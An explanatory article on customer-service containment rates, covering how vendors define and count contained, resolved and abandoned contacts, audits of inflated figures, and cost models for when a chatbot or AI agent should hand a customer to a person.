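# Containment-rate targets in customer service and the incentive to keep customers from reaching a person

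## What a containment rate is and why firms use one

A containment rate is the share of contacts begun with an automated system that end without transfer to a person. The system may be a recorded phone menu, a chatbot or an AI agent, which can take actions such as issuing a refund as well as answer questions. Firms use the rate to judge how well their automated customer service works and how much staff time it saves, and many set a target for it.

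Higgins, Widdows and colleagues (2021), who work at LivePerson, a company that sells chatbots, list containment among the most common measures in the industry in *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems*. They explain that academic researchers have rarely studied it because most experimental dialogue systems have no staff to transfer a customer to. Much of the published material on containment comes instead from firms that sell the software or advise on buying it, so it may reflect their commercial interests.

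### The path of one contact

*Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center* (Brown, Gans and colleagues, 2005) uses the records of every call to a small Israeli bank's call centre in 1999. Callers first reached the IVR (interactive voice response, the recorded phone menu that answers and routes calls). There they identified themselves, heard information such as their account balance, and could carry out some transactions. About 65% of customers went no further. The other 35% asked for a person and, if no suitable worker was free, joined a queue. Roughly four in five of those got through, and the rest hung up first.

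About 750,000 of the roughly 1.2 million calls that year ended in the menu. Brown and colleagues say these customers completed their service, which is probably right for most balance checks, but the count records only where the calls ended.

A present-day centre has more channels and layers. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) lists help pages, chatbots, email, social media and live staff. Suppose a bank has charged a customer twice. She opens the chat in its app, and a chatbot tries to match her complaint to something it can handle. If it cannot, or if she asks for a person and the system allows it, she goes to a first-line worker, who can look at her account and reverse a simple charge. A disputed charge goes on to a specialist. The chatbot and the first-line worker are both gatekeepers, because each either solves the case or refers it upward. In a "warm" transfer, the worker briefs the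 specialist before leaving the call. In a "cold" transfer, the specialist gets no briefing. *Customer Service Operations* describes cold transfers as more common and strongly disliked by customers.

### The terms

The measures in this field overlap, but they are easiest to tell apart by what a firm has to know to count each one.

| Term | Meaning | What the firm has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | The share of contacts begun with an automated system that end there without transfer to a person | Whether a transfer took place |
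| Deflection rate | The share of would-be contacts that never reach a person, including those ended by a help page before any conversation starts | How many people would otherwise have got in touch, which is an estimate |
| Resolution rate | The share of contacts that ended with the customer's problem solved, by whatever evidence the firm states | Whether the problem went away |
| Escalation | Passing a case from an automated system, or a junior worker, to a person with more knowledge or authority | Where the case went |
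| Silent abandonment | A customer leaves an automated conversation without an answer and without asking for a person | Why the conversation stopped |
| Repeat contact rate | The share of customers who come back about the same matter within a set time, such as seven days | Whether two contacts concern the same matter |

Industry usage is looser than this. Calabrio, a vendor of chatbot analytics, treats "containment" and "deflection" as synonyms in *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics*. It defines a contained conversation as one in which the user solved the problem without a transfer, but warns that a high rate may include conversations that the customer gave up on. Qian, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense*, a paper largely from IBM, define containment as the share of conversations that the chatbot does not hand to a person "for quality reasons",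 which is closer to what firms count. Only the first definition requires the problem to be solved, and a reader of a headline figure often cannot tell which definition applies. The trade site Salesforce Ben, for instance, relays reports that the software company Salesforce resolved 85% of queries on its help site without human intervention. A transfer log can show that no person intervened, but not that the queries were resolved.

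Vendors also use different formulas. ICMI's *IVR Myths Busted* gives the example of a phone system that counts callers who hang up during the "please hold" message as satisfied customers.

Researchers also use variants of these terms. *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) uses "silent abandonment" more narrowly, for customers in a text channel who stop waiting for a human without telling anyone. Text conversations often contain long pauses, so it is hard to tell whether a customer has left or is just slow to reply. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, uses "retrial rate" for repeat contact.

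### From phone menus to AI agents

The containment rate began as a way of valuing saved labour. In a 2002 patent application, *System and method for assessing a call center*, Peterson, Suhm and colleagues wrote that call centres had enthusiastically adopted touch-tone menus because they promised efficient service, but that callers disliked them and most centres concentrated on keeping operating costs down. In a companion patent, *Apparatus and method for quantifying an automation benefit of an automated response* (2005), Peterson and Suhm valued each automated task by estimating how long a worker would have needed to do it.

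Opus Research (2005) reported that companies buying speech recognition, like those that bought early phone menus, mainly wanted to control head count, and that the way to do this was to raise the automation rate and reduce working time per call. In destinationCRM's *Don't Contain Callers…Help Them*, two managers at an automation vendor wrote that call centres in many industries had for years treated high containment as a primary goal. They thought this had backfired, because callers looked for ways round the menu. According to McKinsey's *Getting the best customer service from your IVR*, callers usually do this by pressing zero repeatedly or by repeating the word "agent".

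Chatbots brought containment rates to text conversations. Early commercial chatbots ran on scripts. As Higgins and colleagues explain, a customer-service specialist sets out each step of the conversation, the replies a customer may give, and what the system does next; a reply outside the script produces an error. Later systems classify free text. On the IBM platform that Qian and colleagues describe, software scores a message against each topic the bot covers and treats it as out of scope if the best score falls below a threshold, 0.2 by default. The bot may also ask a clarifying question or offer several topics to choose from, which they describe as a way to increase containment. A designer can therefore change the containment rate through settings like these without making the bot able to solve more problems.

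*Detecting Egregious Conversations between Customers and Virtual Agents* (2017) found that customers' requests for a person were common in chatbot logs. It added that refusing such a request is sometimes reasonable, since there may be no staff on duty, but can still frustrate the customer.

The current stage is AI agents built on language models, which write their own replies and can act in a firm's systems, so they can take on cases that a script could not. Estimates of their use vary. Salesforce, which sells them, surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026 and put adoption at 66% of service organisations, up from 39% a year earlier. Deloitte Digital's *The future of service is the story of now* (2026) reports 35%, based on a survey of contact-centre leaders a few months before Salesforce's. Growth may explain some of the gap, but most of it is probably due to differences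 in who answered and what they counted as an agent. At Alibaba, the hand-off to a worker is now partly automatic. An algorithm monitors the chat for signs of frustration and escalates when it detects them, and workers can also step in earlier on their own judgement.

Tracking case deflection has become normal in customer service. Salesforce's *78% of Customer Service Agents Struggle with Speed vs. Quality* reports that the share of service professionals who said their organisations track it rose from 36% in 2018 to 56% in 2020 and 67% in 2022. The sixth edition of Salesforce's *State of Service*, based on a survey from December 2023 and January 2024, puts the share at 71%. The 2025 edition gives no comparable share, but it reports that service managers who use or plan to use AI agents expect deflection to rise by 18% and service costs to fall by 20%. These surveys do not separate organisations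 that only track deflection from those that also set targets for it or pay people by it.

### Why the number appeals

Containment appeals to firms mainly because it can cut costs. Brown and colleagues note that staff often account for 70% or more of a call centre's spending. In *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs*, written for the research firm Gartner, Moncus (2024) gives a median cost of $1.84 for a self-service contact and $13.50 for one that a worker handles. At those medians, a firm that moved 100,000 contacts a year from staff to self-service would save about $1.2 million. It would keep the saving only if those customers did not contact it again about the same problem and it then paid for fewer hours of work.

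Other cost estimates differ. Deloitte Digital puts the average cost of an assisted contact at $7.80 in 2026, up from $6.70 in 2024. An older Gartner poll, reported in destinationCRM's *Gartner Survey Finds Self Service Insufficient*, put an assisted contact at $8.01 and a self-service contact at about 10 cents in 2019. A firm setting a target should use its own costs instead of these figures. Still, in each comparison between the two, a machine has been much cheaper than a person.

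Sources disagree on whether automation will stay cheaper than human agents. Gartner (2026) forecasts that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, above the cost of many offshore workers, as data centres become more expensive, vendors stop subsidising prices and firms give the systems harder cases. Deloitte Digital says the cost of AI automation is falling faster than the cost of labour, but gives no figure. Gartner's figure is a forecast of the cost per solved problem, so it cannot be compared directly with the $1.84 per contact. But its reasoning about harder cases is plausible, and suggests that the saving is most likely to last for simple, frequent requests.

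Customers also gain from automation. The Israeli bank's phone staff went home at midnight, and about a fifth of the callers who asked for a person gave up in the queue. An automated system can answer at three in the morning and take many callers at once. A contained call is better service for someone who wants an account balance.

Survey findings conflict on whether customers prefer self-service and on how often it solves their issues. The sixth *State of Service* cites a Salesforce survey in which 61% of customers preferred self-service for simple issues, while Deloitte Digital found consumers twice as likely to prefer the phone, even for simple questions. Service professionals told Salesforce that self-service solves an estimated 54% of issues where firms offer it, but consumers who had used it told Deloitte Digital that it solved theirs less than a third of the time. Much of the difference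 may be because the first estimate comes from people who run the systems rather than people who use them.

Firms also use containment rates because they are easy to measure. A phone menu can log every significant step of a call, so counting the calls that weren't transferred takes almost no extra work. To find out whether the customer's problem was solved, the firm has to survey people, listen to recordings or wait to see who contacts it again. The analytics vendor CallMiner says in Call Centre Helper's *Why Containment Is the Wrong Metric in AI Voice Automation* that it is much simpler to record that no transfer happened than to confirm that the problem was solved.

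### The precedent of average handle time

Contact centres have had a similar experience with average handle time, the average time a worker spends on a contact, which managers pushed down for decades. According to a CallMiner post, managers earned bonuses for low averages, and workers responded by rushing customers, cutting off complicated calls and avoiding research or escalation. The post offers no data, and CallMiner sells an alternative.

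Brown and colleagues report that 7% of the bank's staffed calls in the first ten months of 1999 lasted under ten seconds. The manager found that workers were hanging up on customers to get extra rest, which would also have made the average call time look better. After the bank took steps in October, the share fell to 2%. Brown and colleagues do not claim that a pay scheme caused the hang-ups at this bank, but they write that the practice is not uncommon and often results from incentives that put too much weight on short calls.

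CallMiner calls containment the new handle time. Both figures track what service costs but don't measure whether customers got help. They differ in who is responsible for the bad service. A worker who hangs up on a customer is breaking a rule, and managers can easily spot very short calls if they look. But a chatbot that sends customers round in circles may be working exactly as its designers intended, and doing so for every customer at once.

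Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure, because people find ways to improve the number without improving what it was meant to measure. A firm can raise its containment rate by solving more problems or by making staff harder to reach, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two.

The second idea is sludge, friction that makes it harder for people to get what they want or are entitled to. A menu with no option to reach a person is sludge, and so is a chatbot that responds to a third request for help by sending the same article again. Not all friction is sludge. A question that directs the caller to the right department takes her a few seconds to answer and spares her a transfer.

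### Who sets the target, whose work it scores and who bears the result

Senior managers are usually the first in a firm to use containment rates. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* says that the rates regularly appear in business cases for voice AI, and later in board reports and arguments for further automation. According to Deloitte Digital, firms expect contact-centre leaders to improve service and raise revenue while they "do more with less".

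Firms then judge whoever runs the automated system by this score. Calabrio assumes that any chatbot owner's performance measures will include containment. Firms can also judge an outside vendor by it, where the contract ties fees to contacts that end without a transfer.

Containment mostly affects customers, who save time when the automated system works and lose time when it does not. It also affects first-line workers, because they get the cases the system could not resolve. In the sixth *State of Service*, 71% of frontline staff at organisations with AI said that their cases had become more complex over the past year, compared with 55% at organisations without it. The survey cannot show that AI was the cause, though one would expect staff to get harder cases once AI handles the easy ones.

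## Counting contained contacts

A containment rate depends on which contacts a firm counts and which of them it treats as contained, so two firms with identical service can report quite different rates.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations in a month, each with a different customer. In 4,000 of them, the customer confirms that the problem is solved. Another 2,500 end in silence, including 1,500 in which the customer never typed anything. A further 1,000 customers ask for a person and leave without reaching one. The remaining 2,500 also ask for a person, and the bot hands them over to staff. Within seven days, 2,000 of the 7,500 contained customers come back about the same matter.

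| Rate | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | Conversations without a transfer ÷ all conversations | 7,500 ÷ 10,000 = 75% |
| Containment rate, engaged sessions only | The same, leaving out sessions in which the customer typed nothing | 6,000 ÷ 8,500 = 71% |
| Containment rate, net of returns | (Conversations without a transfer − those whose customer returned within seven days) ÷ all conversations | 5,500 ÷ 10,000 = 55% |
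| Confirmed resolution rate | Conversations in which the customer confirmed a solution ÷ all conversations | 4,000 ÷ 10,000 = 40% |
| Escalation rate | Conversations handed to a person ÷ all conversations | 2,500 ÷ 10,000 = 25% |
| Silent abandonment rate | Customers who left without an answer and without asking for a person ÷ all conversations | Unknown, at most 25% |
| Repeat contact rate, contained customers | Contained customers who returned within seven days ÷ all contained customers | 2,000 ÷ 7,500 = 27% |
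| Request-honoured rate | Customers who reached a person ÷ customers who asked for one | 2,500 ÷ 3,500 = 71% |
| Deflection rate | (Contained conversations + contacts that help pages prevented) ÷ (all conversations + contacts that help pages prevented) | 83% if help pages prevented 5,000 contacts, 79% if they prevented 2,000 |

### All sessions or only engaged ones

A session in which the customer types nothing never leads to a transfer, so it counts as contained and raises the containment rate. Excluding the 1,500 blank sessions lowers the rate from 75% to 71%.

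The effect can be much larger in practice. *AI Revolution on Chat Bot* (Peng, Swiatek and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial that Microsoft ran from May to October 2023 on a support bot that its own software developers used for login and access problems. Some sessions went to an older bot that led users through menus to a document. The rest went to a bot built on GPT language models, which answered typed questions from the same documents. Of 3,296 sessions, 1,413 were engaged, meaning the user asked the new bot a question and got a reply, or used at least one function of the old one. Users escalated 165 sessions to an engineer, which is 11.7% of engaged sessions, the figure the paper reports, or 5.0% of all sessions. The containment rate is therefore 88% if only engaged sessions count and 95% if all sessions do.

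Peng and colleagues explain many of the empty sessions. The bot took 5 to 30 seconds to log a user in, and some people refreshed the page while they waited, which left an unused session. Others had clicked on the wrong page. Engaged sessions were therefore the better denominator here, though they made the bot look worse. The choice is less clear on a public website, because a blank session may also come from a customer who saw nothing useful in the opening menu and gave up. A firm can avoid the dispute by reporting the rate with both denominators.

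The denominator matters less for comparing two bots on the same traffic. In one trial, users escalated 7.9% of engaged sessions with the GPT-based bots and 17.1% with the old one, and engagement rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial did not test whether the answers were right.

Microsoft's commercial products also use different denominators. Copilot Studio, its tool for building chatbots and AI agents, calculates the resolution rate as a share of engaged sessions, while the Dynamics 365 contact-centre dashboard divides by all sessions. With the 4,000 confirmed solutions in the example, the rate would be 47% by the first method and 40% by the second.

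The two products also differ in what they count as one contact. According to Microsoft's *Analytics considerations for Copilot Studio vs Dynamics 365 Omnichannel*, Copilot Studio may split an exchange into several sessions where Dynamics records one conversation, so the same chat can produce different resolution, escalation and abandonment rates. Suppose a customer asks the bot for a branch's opening hours, gets them, then asks about a disputed charge and is transferred to a worker. Dynamics would record one conversation with a transfer, while Copilot Studio might record two sessions, the first of which the bot contained.

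### When a silent conversation ends

Because a chat often has no clear end, the software closes it after a set time. That time can differ even within one supplier's documentation. Microsoft's *Analyze conversational agents* gives 30 minutes before an unfinished session counts as abandoned, but a separate Microsoft list of metrics gives 60. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* gives its more advanced messaging agents a default of two hours from the first message, which clients can extend to 72 hours. For email, the period is fixed at 72 hours.

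A short session limit tends to raise containment. A customer might get an answer at nine in the morning, try it, and come back at noon to ask for a person. If the session closed at eleven, the log will probably show one contained conversation and one transfer. With a 72-hour limit, it shows only the transfer.

A long time limit can still count unresolved cases as successes if staff are slow to reply. When a customer emails a firm, Zendesk's software can reply with suggested help articles. If the customer clicks on one and neither the customer nor a worker writes again within 72 hours, Zendesk counts an automated resolution, even if the customer is still waiting for a worker to answer. In a comment under Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one client noted that replies can take longer than 72 hours in peak season. The client had checked 100 tickets and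 found that about 30% were not resolved.

### Customers who leave without a word

In the example, 1,000 customers typed something and then went silent, and the transfer log does not show how many of them had given up.

In *1-800-ASK-USPS* (2021), the US Postal Service's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined a phone menu that took more than 90 million calls in fiscal year 2020. The Postal Service aimed to contain 80% of calls and had reached 78% in the first eight months of fiscal 2021, up from 62% in 2018. It counted every call without a transfer as contained, even if the caller hung up partway through the menu. The inspector general concluded that the rate was overstated.

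How far it was overstated is unknown. The Postal Service recorded whether callers stayed for a thank-you message at the end, and most contained calls ended before it. Many of those callers had presumably heard their tracking status and hung up satisfied. But nearly four in ten respondents to the 2020 survey said the system had not resolved their issue. The survey went to callers who had completed a menu path, so it probably missed many who gave up earlier.

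The breakdown by type of call also gives reason for doubt. The system labelled every call a "general inquiry" until the caller's choices placed it in another category. Calls that kept that label made up nearly half the total, and the menu contained 93% of them. Some were probably from people who hung up before choosing anything. The containment rate for all other calls was roughly 64%.

The Postal Service agreed to report completed and abandoned calls separately, and planned to finish the change by the end of 2022.

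Suppliers of customer-service software differ in how they count a contact when the customer stops replying. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* complains that the market's definition of resolution "varies wildly".

Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin and charges by the outcome. It counts a resolution if the customer confirms that the answer helped or "exits the conversation without requesting further assistance". It calls the second kind an assumed resolution and says this includes a frustrated customer who leaves. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply, Intercom counts the conversation as abandoned.

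Microsoft makes a similar distinction in Copilot Studio. For agents that run on generative AI, a session counts as "resolved implied" if it times out while the agent has no task waiting for the user's input. An engaged session that is neither resolved nor escalated counts as abandoned, and Microsoft calls the abandonment rate a "fail-quietly signal".

Genesys, which makes contact-centre software, by contrast excludes abandoned sessions from containment in its *Virtual Agent performance dashboard*. It classes a session as abandoned if it "expired due to user inactivity" or if the caller hung up. This is the strictest of the four rules, but it can undercount contained sessions. Read literally, it classes a call as abandoned even if the caller hangs up after hearing the account balance they called for.

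Zendesk uses a language model to judge from the conversation whether the AI agent satisfied the request. Until May 2026, its automated resolution rate included only conversations that passed this check. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) adds a second group, "contained" resolutions, in which the AI agent handled a request "without human involvement or follow-up" but nothing confirmed the outcome.

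The table applies these rules to the example, assuming that the 1,000 customers who typed something and went silent had each received an answer. It does not count as contained the 1,000 who asked for a person but never reached one. Only the Microsoft figure leaves out the blank sessions.

| Supplier's rate | Silence after an answer | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Genesys, containment | Abandoned | 40% |
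| Zendesk, automated resolution before May 2026 | Resolved if a language model judges that the agent satisfied the request | 40% to 50% |
| Zendesk, automated resolution since May 2026 | Resolved, as either "contained" or "verified" | 50% |
| Intercom, resolution | Resolved | 50% |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio, resolution | Resolved | 59% |

A plain count of conversations without a transfer gives 75% for the same month.

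Amazon and Google separate transfers from outcomes. *AI agent metrics*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists a handoff rate and a separate "goal success rate", for which a language model reads the whole session and judges whether the agent met the customer's main objective. Google Cloud sorts conversations into six outcomes, including "abandoned", "partially resolved" and "unknown". The "unknown" category is useful because it spares the firm from guessing. A model that reads only the conversation still can't determine whether a promised refund arrived.

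### Customers who ask for a person

The 1,000 customers who asked for a person and left without reaching one count as contained, as do the 4,000 who confirmed a solution. If the firm had put all 1,000 through, its containment rate would have fallen from 75% to 65%, and its request-honoured rate would have risen from 71% to 100%.

Supplier dashboards may not show these customers either. Intercom's clients can set Fin to collect information before a hand-over. If a customer asks for a person, is asked for details and then stops replying, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved, although the help page that describes this rule also says that clients never pay when a customer explicitly asks for a human. If all 1,000 customers had left this way, Intercom's rate in the example would be 60% instead of 50%.

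Microsoft counts a session as escalated once the escalation step runs, whether or not the customer reaches anyone. By that rule, the example would show up to 3,500 escalations, or 41% of engaged sessions. This is a fair measure of how many people wanted help from staff, but it includes both those who got it and those who did not. On Google's newer agent builder, the escalation rate depends on a signal that the developer must set up. Google Cloud suggests instructing the agent to send the signal when the customer asks for a live agent, so this rate may also include customers who never reached one.

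To calculate a request-honoured rate, a firm therefore has to log both the request and the moment a person answers. Logging the transfer into a queue is not enough, because customers may hang up while waiting, as about a fifth of callers who asked for a person did at the Israeli bank. If the same share of the 2,500 transferred customers hung up, only 2,000 of 3,500 would reach a person, giving a request-honoured rate of 57%, while containment would stay at 75%.

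Some transfers are supposed to happen. Microsoft gives the example of a bank rule that sends any money transfer of more than $25,000 to a worker, and labels such escalations "system intended". Qian and colleagues' definition covers only hand-overs "for quality reasons", so it would presumably not count these as failures. If 500 of the 2,500 transfers in the example were of this kind, a firm could report 80% containment. There is a good argument for excluding them, since the USPS Office of Inspector General treats high transfer rates to specialist units as a good sign because those units are more likely to resolve the caller's issue. But the firm should list the exempt cases in advance, or it can later reclassify awkward transfers as intended ones.

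### Customers who come back

Excluding the 2,000 contained customers who returned within seven days lowers the rate to 55%, the largest correction in the example. Microsoft also uses seven days in its definition of first-contact resolution. The right window depends on the problem. A customer whose refund should take ten days has no reason to complain on day seven, while a customer whose account is still locked will return within the hour. A longer window catches more failures but also more unrelated contacts.

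The main difficulty is recognising a returning customer. Zendesk treats one person's visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, but its rule does not mention a customer who phones instead. If 1,200 of the 2,000 returning customers phoned, a firm that checked only its chat log would find 800 returns and report 67%.

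Microsoft's support-bot trial recorded who each user was during its last month. Of 310 engaged sessions in that month, 263 were the user's first, so about 15% came from people who had already opened the bot, though not necessarily about the same problem. Peng and colleagues repeated their comparison on first sessions alone and found escalation rates of 6.3% for the GPT-based bots and 20.4% for the old one. A shop whose visitors chat without signing in can't separate first sessions from repeat ones unless it asks for an order number or email address.

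Even the 55% includes some customers who never returned because they gave up or went to a competitor, so it is not a resolution rate. The 40% confirmed resolution rate leaves out people who got their answer and closed the window without confirming, and it may include some who said yes too soon and came back two days later.

### When the supplier changes the formula

A firm's rate can also change because its supplier has redefined it. Zendesk warned clients in May 2026 that their automated resolution rate might rise once the numerator included contained conversations. In Zendesk's example, the rate could go from 40% to 50% with no change in service. Zendesk still shows verified resolutions separately and bills only for those.

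Zendesk also applied its new categories to conversations up to two years old, so a client's chart may show no jump in May. A manager who compares the new chart with a target from 2025 could easily conclude that the bot had been beating the target all along. In a related notice, Zendesk (2026) said that the old categories would remain in data exports for six more months, until around the start of December. A client that did not save them by then may be unable to rebuild its earlier series.

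The practical remedy is to write the formula into the target, including the time limit and how blank sessions are treated, and to keep the raw counts as well as the percentage.

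## Deciding how many contacts the machine should keep

An automated system either answers each contact or passes the customer to a person. If a firm knows roughly what each option costs, it can work out which contacts the system should keep. The right containment rate is those contacts as a share of the total.

### The handover rule

*Act or Escalate* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states the rule for AI agents, but the rule works for any system with an estimate of how likely it is to be right. Let p be the chance that the machine is right, H the cost of a handover and E the cost of an error, and assume that a correct answer costs nothing.

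- If the machine answers, the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it hands over, the cost is H.
- It should therefore hand over when H < (1 − p) × E, which is the same as p < 1 − H/E.

If a handover costs $6 and an error $24, the threshold is 1 − 6/24, or 75%. At exactly 75%, both choices cost $6.

The threshold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If a wrong answer about a stolen bank card costs $240, the machine should hand the customer to a person unless its confidence is at least 97.5%. If a wrong answer about opening hours costs only $5, which is less than the handover costs, the machine should always answer.

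The hard part is deciding what to include in H and E. *Outsourcing a Two‐Level Service Process* (2012) adds up the costs of staffing, customers' waiting and "mistreatment", meaning a gatekeeper's failed attempts to solve the problem. For a chatbot, E should cover the customer's wasted time and any money lost, as well as the firm's own costs from repeat contacts and lost business. Firms record wages but seldom customers' time, so they are more likely to set E too low than H.

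DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju treat the human's decision as correct by definition, but staff make mistakes. If staff are right with probability q, the threshold drops to q − H/E. When q is 90%, the machine in the example should hand over below 65% instead of 75%.

The rule also requires a sound estimate of p. If the machine's estimate is ten points too high, a 75% threshold works like a 65% one, and the machine keeps too many cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. AI models vary widely in how well they follow the rule, so a firm is safer estimating p from a checked sample of past cases of each type than relying on the machine's own confidence.

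### An example with 1,000 contacts

Suppose a firm receives 1,000 contacts a week, and each handover costs it $6 and each bot error $24. The bot has a 95% chance of success on 500 of the contacts, 80% on another 200 and 50% on the remaining 300. The first two groups are above the 75% threshold, so the bot should keep those 700 contacts and hand over the other 300. It will make about 25 errors in the first group and 40 in the second. Those 65 errors cost $1,560 and the handovers cost $1,800, for a total of $3,360.

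Now suppose a manager sets a containment target of 90%. To meet it, the bot has to keep 200 of the hard contacts. Keeping each one costs $12 in expected errors, while handing it over costs $6, so the total cost rises by $1,200 to $4,560.

The table shows the cost at several containment rates, assuming that the bot keeps the easiest contacts first and staff make no errors. The last two columns split that cost, assuming the firm pays for every handover but bears only $4 of each $24 error.

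| Containment rate | Errors | Total cost | Firm's share | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $0 |
| 50% | 25 | $3,600 | $3,100 | $500 |
| 70% | 65 | $3,360 | $2,060 | $1,300 |
| 90% | 165 | $4,560 | $1,260 | $3,300 |
| 100% | 215 | $5,160 | $860 | $4,300 |

Letting the bot keep all 1,000 contacts would cost $1,800 more than handing over the 300 hard cases. A manager who looked only at the bot's average performance would miss this, because its success rate across all the contacts would be 78.5%, which is above the threshold.

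The best rate also changes when the mix of cases changes. Suppose the firm improves its help pages and this prevents 300 of the easiest contacts. Of the 700 that remain, the bot should keep 400, or 57%. Service has improved, but a manager with a 70% target now misses it. To meet the target, the bot would have to keep another 90 contacts, all of them hard, at an extra cost of $540.

A fixed target can also become too low. If the bot improved from 50% to 80% on the hard contacts, it should keep all 1,000.

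### When customers bear the cost of errors

If two in three of the customers a firm failed came back and took up $6 of staff time each, while the rest gave up, the firm would bear an average of only $4 per error. Customers would bear the other $20. If the firm counted only its own costs, its threshold would be 1 − 6/4, which is below zero, so it would never hand anyone over. Moving from 70% containment to 100% would save the firm $1,200, cutting its own cost from $2,060 to $860, but customers would lose $3,000 more, raising the total cost from $3,360 to $5,160.

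This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it. A manager who compares the staffing budget with the cost of complaints and refunds will find that containing every contact is cheapest, because the accounts leave out most of the harm. In this example, the firm would want to hand over the hard cases only if it bore more than $12 of the cost of each error.

Firms bear different shares of the loss when a bot fails a customer. A shop whose customers can easily go elsewhere loses sales, while a water company with a local monopoly loses very little. Some firms profit when customers give up, for instance on a refund. The larger the customers' share of the loss, the further the firm's preferred containment rate is likely to rise above the best rate overall.

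### Gatekeepers and knowledge hierarchies

Economists studied this problem with human workers long before chatbots. *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (Garicano, 2000) examines how a firm should divide up knowledge when it is costly to match each problem with someone who can solve it. In the model, front-line workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the rest up to specialists. Specialists can then spend their time on problems that need their knowledge, and front-line workers do not have to learn things they would rarely use.

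In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organisation of US lawyers to estimate that a hierarchy in which hard problems move up raises the industry's output by at least 30%. The figure comes from a model fitted to law firms, so it is a poor guide to the size of the gain in a contact centre. But the reasoning supports automation, since a chatbot that handles balance checks leaves staff free for disputed charges. It supports escalation equally, because the hierarchy works only if the hard problems reach those staff.

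Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, model a gatekeeper who is less likely to succeed with harder problems. They work out the best referral rate for the firm, given the cost of treatment at each level. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2020) write in *Gatekeepers at Work* that the best rate for the system depends on the cost of failure and on how complex customers' needs are. A containment target that ignores both of these factors would match the best rate only by chance.

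Shumsky and Pinker then consider how a firm should pay a gatekeeper when only the gatekeeper can see how hard each case is and how good they are at solving it. A bonus based only on referral rates does not always produce the result the firm would choose if it had the same information, so the firm may also need to pay a bonus for the number of customers served. One likely reason is that a gatekeeper paid only to avoid referrals has no incentive to work quickly, and can spend a long time on cases that a specialist would settle in minutes.

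Gatekeepers also differ in ability. Shumsky and Pinker show that a firm with two types of gatekeeper may be able to offer two contracts, so that each type picks the one that suits it, or a single contract that leads both to make the right referrals. Either way, the stronger gatekeeper would normally refer fewer customers. Likewise, a bot that handles only delivery questions should have a different containment rate from one that also handles fraud.

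### Warm transfers, cold transfers and queues

So far we have assumed that the cost of a handover is fixed, but in practice it depends on how the firm transfers the customer and how busy the staff are. *Customer Service Operations* models a worker who has an ordered list of possible solutions, each with a known duration and chance of success. After each failed attempt, the worker can try the next solution or make a warm or cold transfer.

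A warm transfer takes more of the first worker's time because the worker has to brief the specialist, and it takes longer still if no specialist is free. A cold transfer lets the worker take the next customer at once but takes more of the specialist's time.

Whether a cold or a warm transfer is cheaper therefore depends on how busy both levels are. A queue of new customers favours cold transfers because it makes the first worker's time more valuable. A shortage of free specialists also favours them. When there is no queue and a specialist is available, a warm transfer is more likely to be worth the time. In a survey for the same paper, customers preferred warm transfers even when these meant a longer wait. A firm that counts only its own costs will make too many cold transfers, for the same reason that it will contain too many contacts.

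The best policy can be complicated, but a simple one does almost as well. Under the simple policy, the worker makes a number of attempts that depends on how busy each level is, and then transfers the customer. In simulations with randomly chosen costs and success rates, the simple policy was the best possible one more than 95% of the time, and its average loss was at most 0.006%.

In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) apply similar reasoning to a chatbot backed by a human worker. Every request goes to the chatbot first, and the firm decides how much to spend on it, for example on computing. Spending more raises the chance that the bot solves the problem. Requests it fails to solve wait for the worker in separate queues, one for each type of request. The firm does not know at the start how good the bot is at each type or how long the worker will take, so it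 has to learn both while keeping the queues under control.

Montanari and colleagues give a policy for doing this and prove that, over time, its average cost per request approaches that of a firm that knew everything from the start. In their model, a backlog of one type of request is a reason to spend more on automating that type.

The handover rule gives the same result. If a long queue raises the cost of a handover from $6 to $9, the threshold falls from 75% to 62.5%. If it raises the cost to $13, the threshold falls to 46%, and the bot in the example should keep even the hard contacts. So a bot can reasonably keep more contacts during a sudden rush.

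A firm that cuts its staff lengthens the queue, which makes every handover slower and more expensive. It can then use the rule to justify a higher containment rate. To prevent this, the firm should calculate H for a properly staffed centre.

### How a chatbot can raise service quality

*Customer Service Operations* also considers how good a chatbot a firm should build. It assumes that each further gain in the bot's success rate costs more than the last, and that the bot makes a cold transfer of every customer it fails to help. The bot's containment rate therefore equals its success rate, which is often not true of real bots.

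The best success rate varied greatly with costs. When development was cheap and its cost rose slowly, the best bot for the firm solved 83% to 90% of requests. When the cost started low but rose steeply, the best bot solved only 28% or 29%. When development was expensive and wages were low, the firm did best with no bot at all. The paper, which a journal accepted in January 2025, treats the more expensive scenarios as more realistic. AI has improved a lot since then, so the cheap scenario probably fits more firms today, but the best rate will still differ between firms.

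In one scenario with medium wages, a firm without a chatbot does best with three workers who make a cold transfer whenever their first attempt fails. Its profit is 1.70 per period, in the model's units. Adding a bot that solves about 30% of requests raises profit to 2.40, even if the workers carry on as before. The bot also reduces their load, which gives them time for a second attempt. If they use that time to see each case through instead of transferring customers, profit rises to 2.70, because better service attracts more customers.

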